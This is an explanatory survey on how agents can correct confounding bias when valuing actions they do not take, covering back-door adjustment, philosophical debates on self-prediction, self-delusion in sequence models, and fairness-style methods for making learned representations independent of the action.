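# Action-independent representations and how an agent values the choices it does not make

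## What goes wrong when an agent estimates the value of actions it may not take?

An action-independent representation is a learned summary of data whose distribution stays the same whichever action an agent took. The idea comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where engineers train summaries that contain no information about a protected attribute such as sex or race. Treating the agent's own action as the protected attribute might correct a known bias in how agents learn. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate the outcome of each available action, including those it won't take. These estimates can be wrong because the reasons for the agent's past actions may also have affected the outcomes.

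*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. If both kinds work equally well, the expensive treatments will still have worse outcomes in the hospital's records, because the doctor gave them to sicker patients. A program that ranked treatments by average outcome would therefore learn to avoid the expensive ones.

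### Basic terms

An action, written A, is the option the agent takes. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Utility, written U, is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, utility is usually called reward. A representation, written Z, is a learned summary of data, such as a short list of the objects in an image instead of its millions of pixels. The encoder is the function that computes the representation.

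Two variables are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Mutual information measures dependence as the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, as with two separate coin tosses. A fair coin toss and an accurate report of it have one bit of mutual information.

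A confounder influences both the action and the outcome, as the severity of the illness does in the doctor's case. Overlap, or positivity, means that every action has a positive probability in every situation under consideration. *Optimal Policy Learning for Multi-Action Treatment with Risk Preference using Stata* (2025) explains that overlap is needed in practice because the data cannot support an estimate of how a group would have fared under a treatment it never received.

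The word "value" can refer to three different quantities. The first is the conditional value of an action, E[U|A=a], which is the average utility in the cases where the agent took it. The second is the interventional value, E[U|do(a)], which is the average utility if an outside intervention set the action to a in every case, regardless of what normally determines the action. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. Conditioning on a zero reading from a working gauge picks out machines with little or no pressure in the boiler, but intervening by breaking the gauge and forcing its needle to zero leaves the pressure unchanged.

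The counterfactual value of an action is the utility it would have brought in a particular past case where a different action was taken. For example, if someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away, we may want to know whether it would have gone away without the aspirin. An average over all headaches cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what this headache was like. Kaddour and colleagues explain that the standard calculation has three steps: inferring the unobserved circumstances from what happened, changing the action, and working out the new outcome under the same circumstances.

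In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) match these quantities to three levels of activity, which they call, from lowest to highest, seeing, doing and imagining. Data from one level do not in general determine the quantities at higher levels. An agent can therefore have unlimited records of what followed its actions and still lack the value it needs to choose among them.

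### A case where the ranking reverses

Suppose a hidden condition C is present half the time. The agent takes action 1 with probability 0.8 when C is present and 0.2 when it is absent; otherwise it takes action 0. Action 1 has a utility of 1 and action 0 has a utility of 0, but C lowers the utility of either action by 10 when it is present. The action has no influence on C, so action 1 is better by one unit whether or not C is present.

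The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses these utilities for a fictional world in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and mildly pleasant. The probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for everyone else. The chapter doesn't specify the overall probability of cancer, but it would be one half for an agent who takes the two actions equally often.

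A thousand cases would on average look like this:

| | C present | C absent | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent took action 1 | 400 cases at −9 | 100 cases at 1 | −7 |
| Agent took action 0 | 100 cases at −10 | 400 cases at 0 | −2 |

The conditional values are −7 for action 1 and −2 for action 0, so action 1 looks worse by five units. If the action were set to 1 in all thousand cases, C would still be present in 500 of them and the average would be −4. Setting it to 0 in every case would give −5. These averages are the interventional values, and by them action 1 is better by one unit.

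This error can lead the agent to a worse policy. Under its original policy, the agent averages −4.5. If it relies on the conditional values and switches permanently to action 0, it expects −2 but gets −5.

Counterfactual values differ again. If an agent took action 1 and received −9, it can infer that C was present and that action 0 would have brought −10. If it received 1, it can infer that C was absent and that action 0 would have brought 0. Neither counterfactual value equals the interventional value of −5, which is their average.

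### The standard cure

Both the conditional and the interventional value are averages of the same utilities. Only the weights differ:

E[U|A=a] = Σ_c E[U|A=a, C=c] · P(c|a)

E[U|do(a)] = Σ_c E[U|A=a, C=c] · P(c)

The conditional value weights each state of C by how common it is among the cases where the agent took a, while the interventional value weights it by how common it is overall. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two equations for reinforcement-learning agents, with the agent's observed state added to every term. Using the second equation to compute the interventional value from recorded data is called back-door adjustment, because in a causal diagram the misleading path between action and outcome enters the action from behind, through an arrow that points into it.

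In the running example, back-door adjustment recovers the interventional values from observational records. The value of action 1 is 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and the value of action 0 is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5.

The formula works because intervening on the action changes neither how common C is nor how the outcome responds to C and the action together, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) show in *The Effects of Interventions*. They apply the formula to 700 patients, some of whom took a drug. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it; among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. The drug still looks harmful in the pooled records because women, who recovered less often, took it far more often. Adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did.

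This correction works only if somebody recorded C, or other variables that can stand in for it. The causal order also matters, because adjusting for the wrong variable introduces an error where there was none. In another example from Pearl and colleagues, a drug changes patients' blood pressure, which is measured at the end of the study, and nothing confounds the treatment. The raw comparison is correct, and adjusting for blood pressure makes it wrong. Under their back-door criterion, a set of variables is suitable for adjustment only if none of them is an effect of the action and together they block every path that has an arrow into the action.

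The remaining requirement is overlap, which an example from Bareinboim and colleagues happens to violate. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. On an age scale from 0 to 1, patients recover under treatment 0 if they are below 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if they are below some lower limit, say 0.2. The records then show no recoveries under treatment 0 and 25% under treatment 1. If everyone received the same treatment, treatment 0 would cure 40% and treatment 1 only 20%. Knowing the patients' ages would not be enough to repair the estimate, because the records contain no outcomes for younger patients under treatment 0.

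### How the agent's own choice distorts the estimate

An agent's choice can distort its estimates of the value of its actions in three ways. The choice and the outcome may share a cause, the agent may mistakenly treat its own past actions as evidence, and it may lack data on actions it is sure it will not take.

C is a shared cause in the running example. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that such a cause is normally not hidden from the agent whose choices it drives. An agent that learns from its own experience has access to the causes of its actions, and the paper proves that conditional and interventional probabilities agree once an estimate conditions on all the direct causes of an action. According to the paper, the danger lies in learning from other agents' records. In its sports example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the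 goal. A coach who sees the player's position but not his health will find that half of the shots score. If the player had to shoot from there regardless of health, a quarter would. The player knows whether he is injured, so when he is healthy he gets one half for both the conditional and the interventional probability.

The proof is sound, but it covers only estimates that use everything that influenced the choice. An agent that learns from an incomplete log of its own past, or from a compressed summary that omits C, is in the same position as the coach when it evaluates its own choices.

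Treating one's own actions as evidence is a separate mistake, and it can occur even when the data and the model are perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) concludes that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects", and illustrates the mistake with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. A model watches an expert who knows the arrangement and always opens the box with the prize, so it correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing the arrangement. If it picks a box at random but treats that pick as if it were the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty. Back-door adjustment over the two arrangements gives the correct probability of one half, because it prevents the model from inferring the contents of the boxes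 from its own pick.

Some researchers reject that lesson. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) design agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, and they defend the resulting inferences as sound wherever other agents resemble the one making the prediction. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself learns something about the copy from its own decision. Philosophers have an older version of this dispute, and its standard test is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor of choices. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by conditional value, while causal decision theory ranks them by expected causal effect. One causal formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* attributes to David Lewis, averages over hypotheses about what depends on the agent's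 act, weighting them by probabilities that do not depend on the act. This is back-door adjustment in another notation. In the running example, an agent that settles on one action for all thousand cases will average −4 or −5, not −2, whichever theory it uses.

When an agent is nearly certain of what it will do, it collects little data about its other actions. If a policy never takes some action in a situation, no amount of experience under that policy can identify the action's reward there, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a similar result and gives the two remedies, which are to try the action or to assume something that links it to actions already tried. Lack of data can also preserve a bias that arose elsewhere. For example, the agent that changed to action 0 because it estimated −2 for that action and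 −7 for action 1 soon finds that action 0 brings −5. Since −5 is still better than −7, the agent keeps taking action 0 and never collects the observations that would correct its estimate for action 1.

### The proposal

A randomised experiment stops the shared cause, C, from influencing the action. If a coin decides the action, C is equally common under both actions, so P(c|a) equals P(c), and the conditional and interventional values are equal without adjustment. However, many agents cannot risk acting at random, and many have no record of C to adjust for.

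The proposal is to get the same benefit through the representation. An encoder turns the agent's data into a summary Z, and training pushes the mutual information between Z and the action towards zero. One common way to do this in fairness research is to train the encoder against a second network that predicts the protected attribute from Z; here that network would predict the action. Another function then predicts utility from Z and a candidate action. The agent scores every option from the same Z, including options it did not take or does not expect to take, so that no option is scored from a summary that already reflects the agent having chosen it.

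This proposal has no single founding paper and draws on several fields. Its training methods come from fair representation learning. Statisticians who estimate treatment effects use a similar method called balancing, which trains features to have the same distribution across actions. Research on credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of an agent's actions deserve credit for a result, provides results about agents themselves, and decision theorists disagree about which value an agent should want. Fairness results do not automatically hold for actions, because a policy selects actions in response to circumstances but does not select attributes such as a person's sex.

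The proposal also differs from the experiment it imitates. The coin makes C itself independent of the action, whereas training an encoder makes only Z independent and leaves C as closely tied to the action as before. The quality of the estimates will therefore depend on what Z keeps and discards.

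## Should an agent's beliefs about its own choice count at all?

An agent's choice can distort its estimates only if the agent draws conclusions from it. Some philosophers argue that an agent should not have a probability for its own act while it is deciding. Isaac Levi summed up this thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn defended a version of it in 1977. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of zero or one, and in the strong form, it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applies both forms only to the current choice, and he allows an agent to predict its later choices as it would a stranger's.

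### Arguments for the thesis

One argument is that an agent has no use for the probabilities of its own acts when deciding between them. To compare its options, the agent needs to know how good the outcome would be given each one, and this doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to choose it.

Another argument, from Spohn, is that betting odds don't measure an agent's degree of belief about its own acts. Decision theorists often measure a degree of belief by the odds at which a person would bet. Somebody who would pay at most 45 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains has a degree of belief of 0.45 in rain. In Rabinowicz's illustration of the problem, action A is worth four units less than action B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, which makes A the better option. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but gains only 2, so B remains better. The agent responds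 to the size of the gain and not to the odds, so its betting doesn't reveal a degree of belief.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if an agent had probabilities for its own acts, the rules of rational choice would exclude none of its options. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and can also bet that it will do a. It controls both the bet and the act, so it can safely buy the bet at any price up to the full payout. If betting odds measure belief, the agent must be certain that it will do a. Then b is no longer a real possibility for it, and a rule requiring it to prefer a excludes nothing. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options.

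In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of the thesis without relying on bets. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency. Similarly, when a host asks her guest if he will have toast today, he thinks about whether to have it. If she then asks whether he expects to order toast, she has in effect repeated her question. Evidence about the guest's habits would help someone else predict his order, but it doesn't help him decide what to order.

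### Replies

Rabinowicz objects that the betting arguments assume too much. Spohn's argument works only if the agent is certain that it will act rationally after taking the bet, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty. Against Levi, he argues that an agent willing to buy a bet and perform the act together may not be willing to buy the bet alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both parts, so this doubt can't arise. He also concedes that an agent could hold probabilities for its options without contradicting itself, and claims only that they would be useless in deliberation. The strong thesis is then a recommendation about how to model choice, which is a weaker claim than the slogan suggests.

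Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis. One of his objections is that gaps in an agent's probabilities would spread to other events. If his wife will worry if he goes to Iraq but not if he goes to Italy, then while he is choosing between them, he can't have a probability for her worrying either. He also finds it odd that onlookers may forecast his choice when he may not, even though he knows more about himself. Liu and Price reply that temporary gaps are common. A detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it has no settled opinion while she is working through new evidence.

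James Joyce argues that agents need beliefs about their own acts. Liu and Price (2019) explain his view in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. An agent grows more confident that it will decide on an act as the act comes to look better, and the decision is complete when the agent is certain. These beliefs make themselves true, so the agent doesn't have to match them to earlier evidence about its habits. They help explain the act but don't justify it. Joyce says it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it, and he keeps act probabilities out of expected utility calculations.

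Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't, but both think a deliberating agent can set aside evidence about what it is likely to do. Their conclusion applies less well to Hájek, because he thinks ordinary evidence about oneself still supports a prediction of one's choice during deliberation.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can be certain of a decision she has not yet made. In her example, she pays neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, though she remains confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she decides to go after all. Her forecast was correct, but she still had to make the decision. According to Hieronymi, deciding is pointless when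 the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, not when the outcome is merely certain. A person with a 30% genetic risk that nothing can alter, for example, faces an uncertain outcome but has nothing to decide.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a middle position, using two cases from Berislav Marušić. One runner has a 30% chance of keeping up her marathon training, and another has a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner can affect her chances, so she should use the figure to plan her training and not treat the outcome as settled.

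### Machines that predict themselves

A program could contain an accurate forecaster of its own choices, such as a second network trained on its logs. On Levi's view, the program could have the forecaster but couldn't use its output to score the current options, or drop an option because the forecaster gave it a low probability. On Joyce's view, the program's belief about its current choice should follow the progress of its deliberation, and it could disregard a forecast based on old logs. Rabinowicz suggests that defenders of the thesis might adopt a modular design, in which one part of the system holds the forecast and the part that chooses has no access to it. On Hájek's view, the program could hold the forecast like any other belief. On Hieronymi's, it could also plan around forecasts of its later decisions.

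Liu and Price use two imaginary machines to show that the answer can depend on how an agent is built. One machine decides by tossing an internal coin, and during the toss it can estimate how the coin will land. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that instead. It can't forecast its choice while choosing, because it needs the processor to make a forecast.

Self-prediction also has a logical limit. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent cannot always be predicted, even by someone who has full information about it, and even if it doesn't choose at random. A simple case is a machine that reads any forecast of its choice and does the opposite, so no forecast it reads can be correct.

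However, an agent that leaves the forecast of its own choice out of the decision will still get the biased estimates in the running example, where a hidden condition C lowers utility and also makes action 1 more likely. The crowding-out thesis is about P(A), the probability of the act, but the bias comes from P(C|A), the probability of the hidden condition given the act. Rabinowicz notes that an agent can have conditional probabilities of this kind without having P(A). The only probabilities needed to calculate the misleading values of −7 and −2 are P(C|A=1) = 0.8 and P(C|A=0) = 0.2.

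A learned model may not be able to avoid implying a probability for the agent's own choice. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities in both directions can together determine the probability of the act. In the running example, if the model also includes the fact that the agent takes action 1 in 80% of cases with C and 20% of cases without it, its probabilities imply that P(A=1) is 0.5.

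### Self-delusion in sequence models

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it, as a language model does with text. Engineers can turn such a model into an agent by training it on records of an expert and having it take the actions it predicts the expert would take. The agent is then prone to treating its own actions as if the expert had chosen them, a mistake Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

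Bayes' rule shows where the mistake enters their prize-or-frog game, the earlier example with two boxes and an expert who always opens the right one. Let Θ be the location of the prize. When a model that doesn't know Θ watches the expert open box 1, it calculates

P(Θ=1|A=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

This inference is correct for the expert's action. But if the model adds its own random pick to its history as an ordinary observation, it applies the same formula to that pick, so it predicts a win in every game but wins only half of them.

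The correction is to use the probability with which the model itself picks a box. Call this Q(a). The model doesn't know where the prize is, so Q(a) is the same for both locations and cancels:

P(Θ=1|do(A=1)) = (Q(1) × ½) / (Q(1) × ½ + Q(1) × ½) = ½.

The model can still learn from the result o of its action. The two ways of updating are

- conditioning: P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ,a)
- intervening: P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o|θ,a)

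Intervening leaves out P(a|θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action if θ were true. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, it still learns that the prize is in box 2.

The effect can build up over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues test a game with five slot-machine arms, in which the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating the expert pulls an arm once and wins nothing. If the model treats its action as an intervention, its probability that this arm is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it conditions on the action, the probability rises to 33%, because the false evidence from the pull outweighs the real evidence from the loss. The conditioning model settled on a wrong arm in two of the paper's three sample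 runs. In one run, it pulled the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. The intervening model tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

Language models can make this mistake with their own text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that cannot identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that includes that name. In the training data, people who named an author often knew who it was, so the model becomes more confident in its guess. The problem is small when the rest of the text already reveals what the writer knew.

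### Teaching a model to discount its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method with two error signals. For observations, the model predicts what will happen next, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to what happened. They call this factual teaching. For actions, the model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows Θ, then reveals what he would have done. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but only the model's own action enters the history. They call this counterfactual teaching because the penalty concerns an action that nobody took.

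The method works because the actions in the history come from a model without access to Θ. The prize is in box 1 in half of the training games where the model opens that box, so the factual signal trains it to predict a prize with probability ½. If a frog appears and the game continues, the expert points to the other box, and the counterfactual signal trains the model to switch. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns the probabilities that treat all its past actions as interventions.

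This method needs an expert who can respond during training. Even unlimited recordings aren't enough. If the model chooses a different action from the expert in a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording might begin with the model's action, but the hidden facts behind it may have been different.

Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on the results of its own actions can also remove the delusion, without an expert. They identify a related problem in which the model misjudges its own future behaviour. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. On average, four of every eight games start with a heart and two of those win,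 while four start with a diamond and one of those wins. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will usually start with a heart too, even though it would have chosen two more diamonds and won if it had started with a diamond.

Retraining corrects this because the model always wins the games it starts with a diamond. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit. They also found improvements in experiments on simple games and synthetic data with Decision Transformers, sequence models that generate actions to reach a target reward. They hope to extend the results to language-model agents, where both problems are harder to measure.

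### What justifies treating an action as an intervention?

The correction for self-delusion assumes a causal order. In the prize-or-frog game, somebody hides the prize before the model chooses a box, and the model doesn't know where it is. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box instead determined where the prize was, the choice really would reveal its location. The probabilities of the recorded games don't show which causal order is correct.

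Real actions may also differ from the interventions in a causal model. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) gives the example of a science-fiction writer whose sales data suggest that romance novels sell better. An ideal intervention would change the genre of her next book and leave everything else as it was. But she can only try to write a romance, and she may not be good at it.

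Johnston and colleagues look for assumptions that would justify treating such a choice as an intervention. The simplest is that outcomes respond to the agent's actions exactly as they did in the recorded data. They show that a large enough set of past observations would then be interchangeable with the results of an experiment, which is usually unreasonable to assume. A more plausible assumption is precedent, which they summarise as "what I can do has been done before, and its consequences observed". The earlier actions must cover all the circumstances that the agent might face. They prove that precedent can justify treating actions as interventions on a particular variable if, in addition, the causal mechanisms do not depend on each other in a fixed way and the data show a suitable conditional independence between variables.

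The records in the prize-or-frog game don't satisfy precedent, because the expert never opened the wrong box. A model can work out the correct probability of ½ only if it learns from another source that a wrong box contains a frog.

### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists, who rank actions by conditional value, have a different remedy, which is to keep the action as evidence but add enough other evidence that the action provides no further information about C. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed versions of this idea, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. The name refers to the urge, or "tickle", that a smoking gene might produce. A smoker who has already noticed the urge learns nothing more about the gene by lighting a cigarette. Eells argued more generally that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through its beliefs and desires, which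 the agent can know.

The running example can test this if C influences the action only through an urge. Suppose the agent feels the urge in 90% of cases with C and 10% of cases without it. It takes action 1 with probability 7/8 when it feels the urge and 1/8 when it doesn't. These figures reproduce the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Once the agent takes the urge into account, it gets these values:

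| | Probability of C | Value of action 1 | Value of action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 0.9 | −8 | −9 |
| No urge | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |

Action 1 is now better by one unit in both rows, which is the correct difference. Averaging over the two equally common rows gives −4 and −5, the interventional values.

In Jeffrey's version, the agent conditions on its final decision instead of an urge. A decision is acceptable only if the chosen act still looks best given that decision. Suppose the act reveals nothing about C beyond what the decision reveals. If the agent has decided on action 1, C has probability 0.8, and action 1 is worth −7 against −8 for action 0. If it has decided on action 0, C has probability 0.2, and action 0 is worth −2 against −1 for action 1, so only the decision to take action 1 is acceptable.

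The defence fails if the agent can't observe its inclination accurately. Suppose its reading of the inclination is correct 80% of the time. The action is then still evidence about the inclination, and therefore about C, so action 1 looks worse by about 3.8 units whichever reading the agent gets, only modestly less than the original five. The reading has to be correct about 98% of the time before action 1 looks better. The defence also fails if C affects the action other than through the inclination, or if a predictor can distinguish between agents whose inclinations feel the same to them.

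A program that chooses its actions at random according to a set of probabilities can avoid inaccurate introspection by recording those probabilities before each choice. Given the recorded probabilities, the random draw provides no further information about C. But if an inclination always determines the action, the records contain no examples of the program having that inclination and taking the other action.

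The tickle defence also conflicts with the proposal to make the agent's representation independent of its action. The defence requires an accurate record of the agent's inclination, but an encoder trained to remove information about the action would have to discard that record, because the inclination best predicts the action.

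## How do methods for removing a protected attribute work, and how would they apply to actions?

Fairness researchers have developed several ways to train an encoder that discards one chosen piece of information, such as a person's sex. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, gave the problem its present form. Deleting the column for sex doesn't solve it, because other columns correlate with sex. Their program instead describes each person by the probabilities of belonging to a small set of prototypes, which are typical data points that the program learns. It minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

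L = w₁ · L_parity + w₂ · L_reconstruction + w₃ · L_prediction

The parity error compares the protected group with everyone else by adding up, across all prototypes, the differences between the two groups' average probabilities. The reconstruction error measures how badly the prototypes reproduce the original data, and the prediction error measures how badly they predict a label, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. Zemel and colleagues envisioned an impartial party building the representation and a vendor who sees nothing else making the predictions.

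Most later methods replace the parity error with a stricter measure, because continuous features can have equal averages in two groups and still have different distributions. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, write the general form as

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · Dep(Z, S)

Here S is the protected attribute, and Dep(Z, S) measures the dependence between Z and S, equaling zero only if they are independent. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two aims. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate Dep.

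The running example shows what each measure detects when the action takes the place of S. If the encoder passes on the hidden condition C unchanged, Z is 1 when C is present and 0 when it is absent. Z is then 1 in 80% of the cases with action 1 and in 20% of the cases with action 0.

### Adversarial training

Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, describes an adversarial method called LAFTR. It has an encoder that computes Z from the data X, a predictor g, an adversary d that tries to predict S from Z, and an optional decoder k, which reconstructs X from Z and S. Their joint loss is

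L = α · L_pred(g(Z), Y) + β · L_rec(k(Z, S), X) + γ · L_adv(d(Z), S)

Y is the label, and L_adv is the adversary's score, which is high when the adversary predicts S well. Training alternates between two steps. The first slightly changes the parameters of the encoder, predictor and decoder to reduce L, while the adversary stays fixed. The second changes the adversary's parameters to increase L, while the other three stay fixed. The decoder receives S directly, so it can reconstruct the data even if Z contains no information about S.

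With two groups, the score is

L_adv = 1 − (average error in group 0) − (average error in group 1)

In the running example, the best adversary guesses action 1 whenever Z is 1. It is wrong 20% of the time in each group, so it scores 0.6. If Z were constant, any adversary's two error rates would add up to 1, so the score would be 0.

Creager proves that the best adversary's score is an upper limit on the unfairness of every yes-or-no classifier that uses Z. Unfairness here means the difference between the groups' rates of positive outputs. If a classifier outputs yes more often for one group, an adversary can use those outputs as guesses about the group, and its score will equal the difference in rates. The limit holds only for the best possible adversary, because a badly trained one underestimates the unfairness.

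Averaging the errors within each group prevents a large group from dominating the score. According to Creager, the more common cross-entropy loss sometimes fails to measure the difference between groups when the data are unbalanced. This would matter for agents, since a policy that strongly prefers one action produces unbalanced data. Creager tested LAFTR on census records of more than 40,000 American adults, with income above $50,000 as the label and gender as the protected attribute. When unfairness had to stay low, the adversarial score designed for a given definition of fairness tended to give the best accuracy under that definition. Elsewhere the results were uneven, and he attributes this to the instability of adversarial training.

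Sadeghi and colleagues point out a deeper weakness. With some loss functions, Z can still depend on S even when an adversary predicts S no better than it would without Z. Suppose a car steers left, straight or right, coded as −1, 0 and 1, and Z reveals only whether it went straight. If left and right are equally common, an adversary that minimises squared error will predict 0 in every case, as it would without Z. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to remove the remaining information about S.

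### Penalties on the distance between groups

The encoder can also do without an adversary if the loss directly measures how far apart the two groups' distributions of Z are. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = ‖ average of ψ(Z) in group 0 − average of ψ(Z) in group 1 ‖²

The function ψ turns Z into a list of features to compare. If ψ(Z) is just Z, the measure compares only the means, and in the running example it equals (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. With a richer ψ, the measure also compares variances and other aspects of the distributions. In practice, programs use a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points. They compute the average similarity within each group, add the two averages, and subtract twice the average similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

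Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, add this penalty to a variational autoencoder. In such a network, the encoder outputs a probability distribution from which the program draws Z, and a decoder reconstructs the data. The full loss is

L = L_VAE + β · MMD

L_VAE includes the error in reconstructing X from Z and S, the error in predicting Y, and a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to a fixed reference. The decoder receives S separately, so the design already favours a Z that is independent of S. Louizos and colleagues added the MMD term because Z can still contain information about S when S and the label are correlated.

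Another measure is the Wasserstein distance, which *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) also calls the "Earth Mover's" distance. It is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. In the running example, 60% of the probability has to move from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.6.

MMD and the Wasserstein distance are integral probability metrics, which search a set of test functions for the one whose average differs most between the groups. *Transfer Learning for Individual Treatment Effect Estimation* (2022) explains that the metric is the Wasserstein distance if the set contains every function whose output never changes faster than its input. The test function has a role like the adversary's, but it comes from a set fixed in advance. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning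 for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) notes that adapting to the data makes an adversary flexible but hard to train.

### Bounds on mutual information

Mutual information would be a natural choice for Dep, but it is difficult to calculate for continuous features with many dimensions. A program can minimise an upper bound on it instead. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) does this for medical treatments. A treatment is already an action, so the derivation can use A directly.

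The encoder sees the patient's data X but not the treatment. Once X is known, Z therefore provides no further information about A, and it follows that

I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A)

In this equation, the information Z contains about the action equals the total information it contains about X minus the information it contains about X for someone who already knows the action. In the running example, where X is C, Z contains one bit about C in total and 0.72 bits about C for someone who knows the action, so it contains 0.28 bits about the action.

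Tang and colleagues then bound each term with something a program can calculate:

- I(Z;X) is at most the average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z)). Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for Z, r(z) is a fixed reference distribution, and KL is a standard measure of how far the first is from the second.
- I(Z;X|A) is at least the average of log p(x|z,a) plus a constant, where p is a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and the action.

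Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives

I(Z;A) ≤ average of [KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z)) − log p(x|z,a)] + constant

The KL term grows with the information Z contains about X. The decoder term improves when Z contains information that helps reconstruct X. Since the decoder already receives the action, a feature of Z that only reveals the action increases the KL term without improving the decoder term. All the networks reduce the same loss, so training doesn't have to balance networks with opposing objectives. However, the constant is usually unknown, and the value of the loss doesn't show how much information about the action remains.

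*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes an earlier fairness method that also minimised mutual information, and whose inventors found adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive. Tang and colleagues compared their own method with adversarial and distance-based ones on simulated treatments with 2 to 18 dimensions. Their method had the smallest error in the average treatment effect at five of the seven sizes tested, but at 12 dimensions its error was 0.0141, compared with 0.0006 for a network called TARNet.

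### Erasing a concept from activations

The methods so far train an encoder. Concept erasure instead edits the activations of a network that has already finished training, where activations are the numbers that pass between its layers. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method called least-squares concept erasure, which needs no training because a formula gives the answer. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept from the activations if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The formula is

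r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

In this formula, x is one set of activations and E[X] is their average. The calculation

1. subtracts the average and rescales the activations with W, so that they have equal variance in all directions and no correlations;
2. uses P to pick out the part that lies in directions correlated with the concept;
3. reverses the rescaling with W⁺ and subtracts the result from x.

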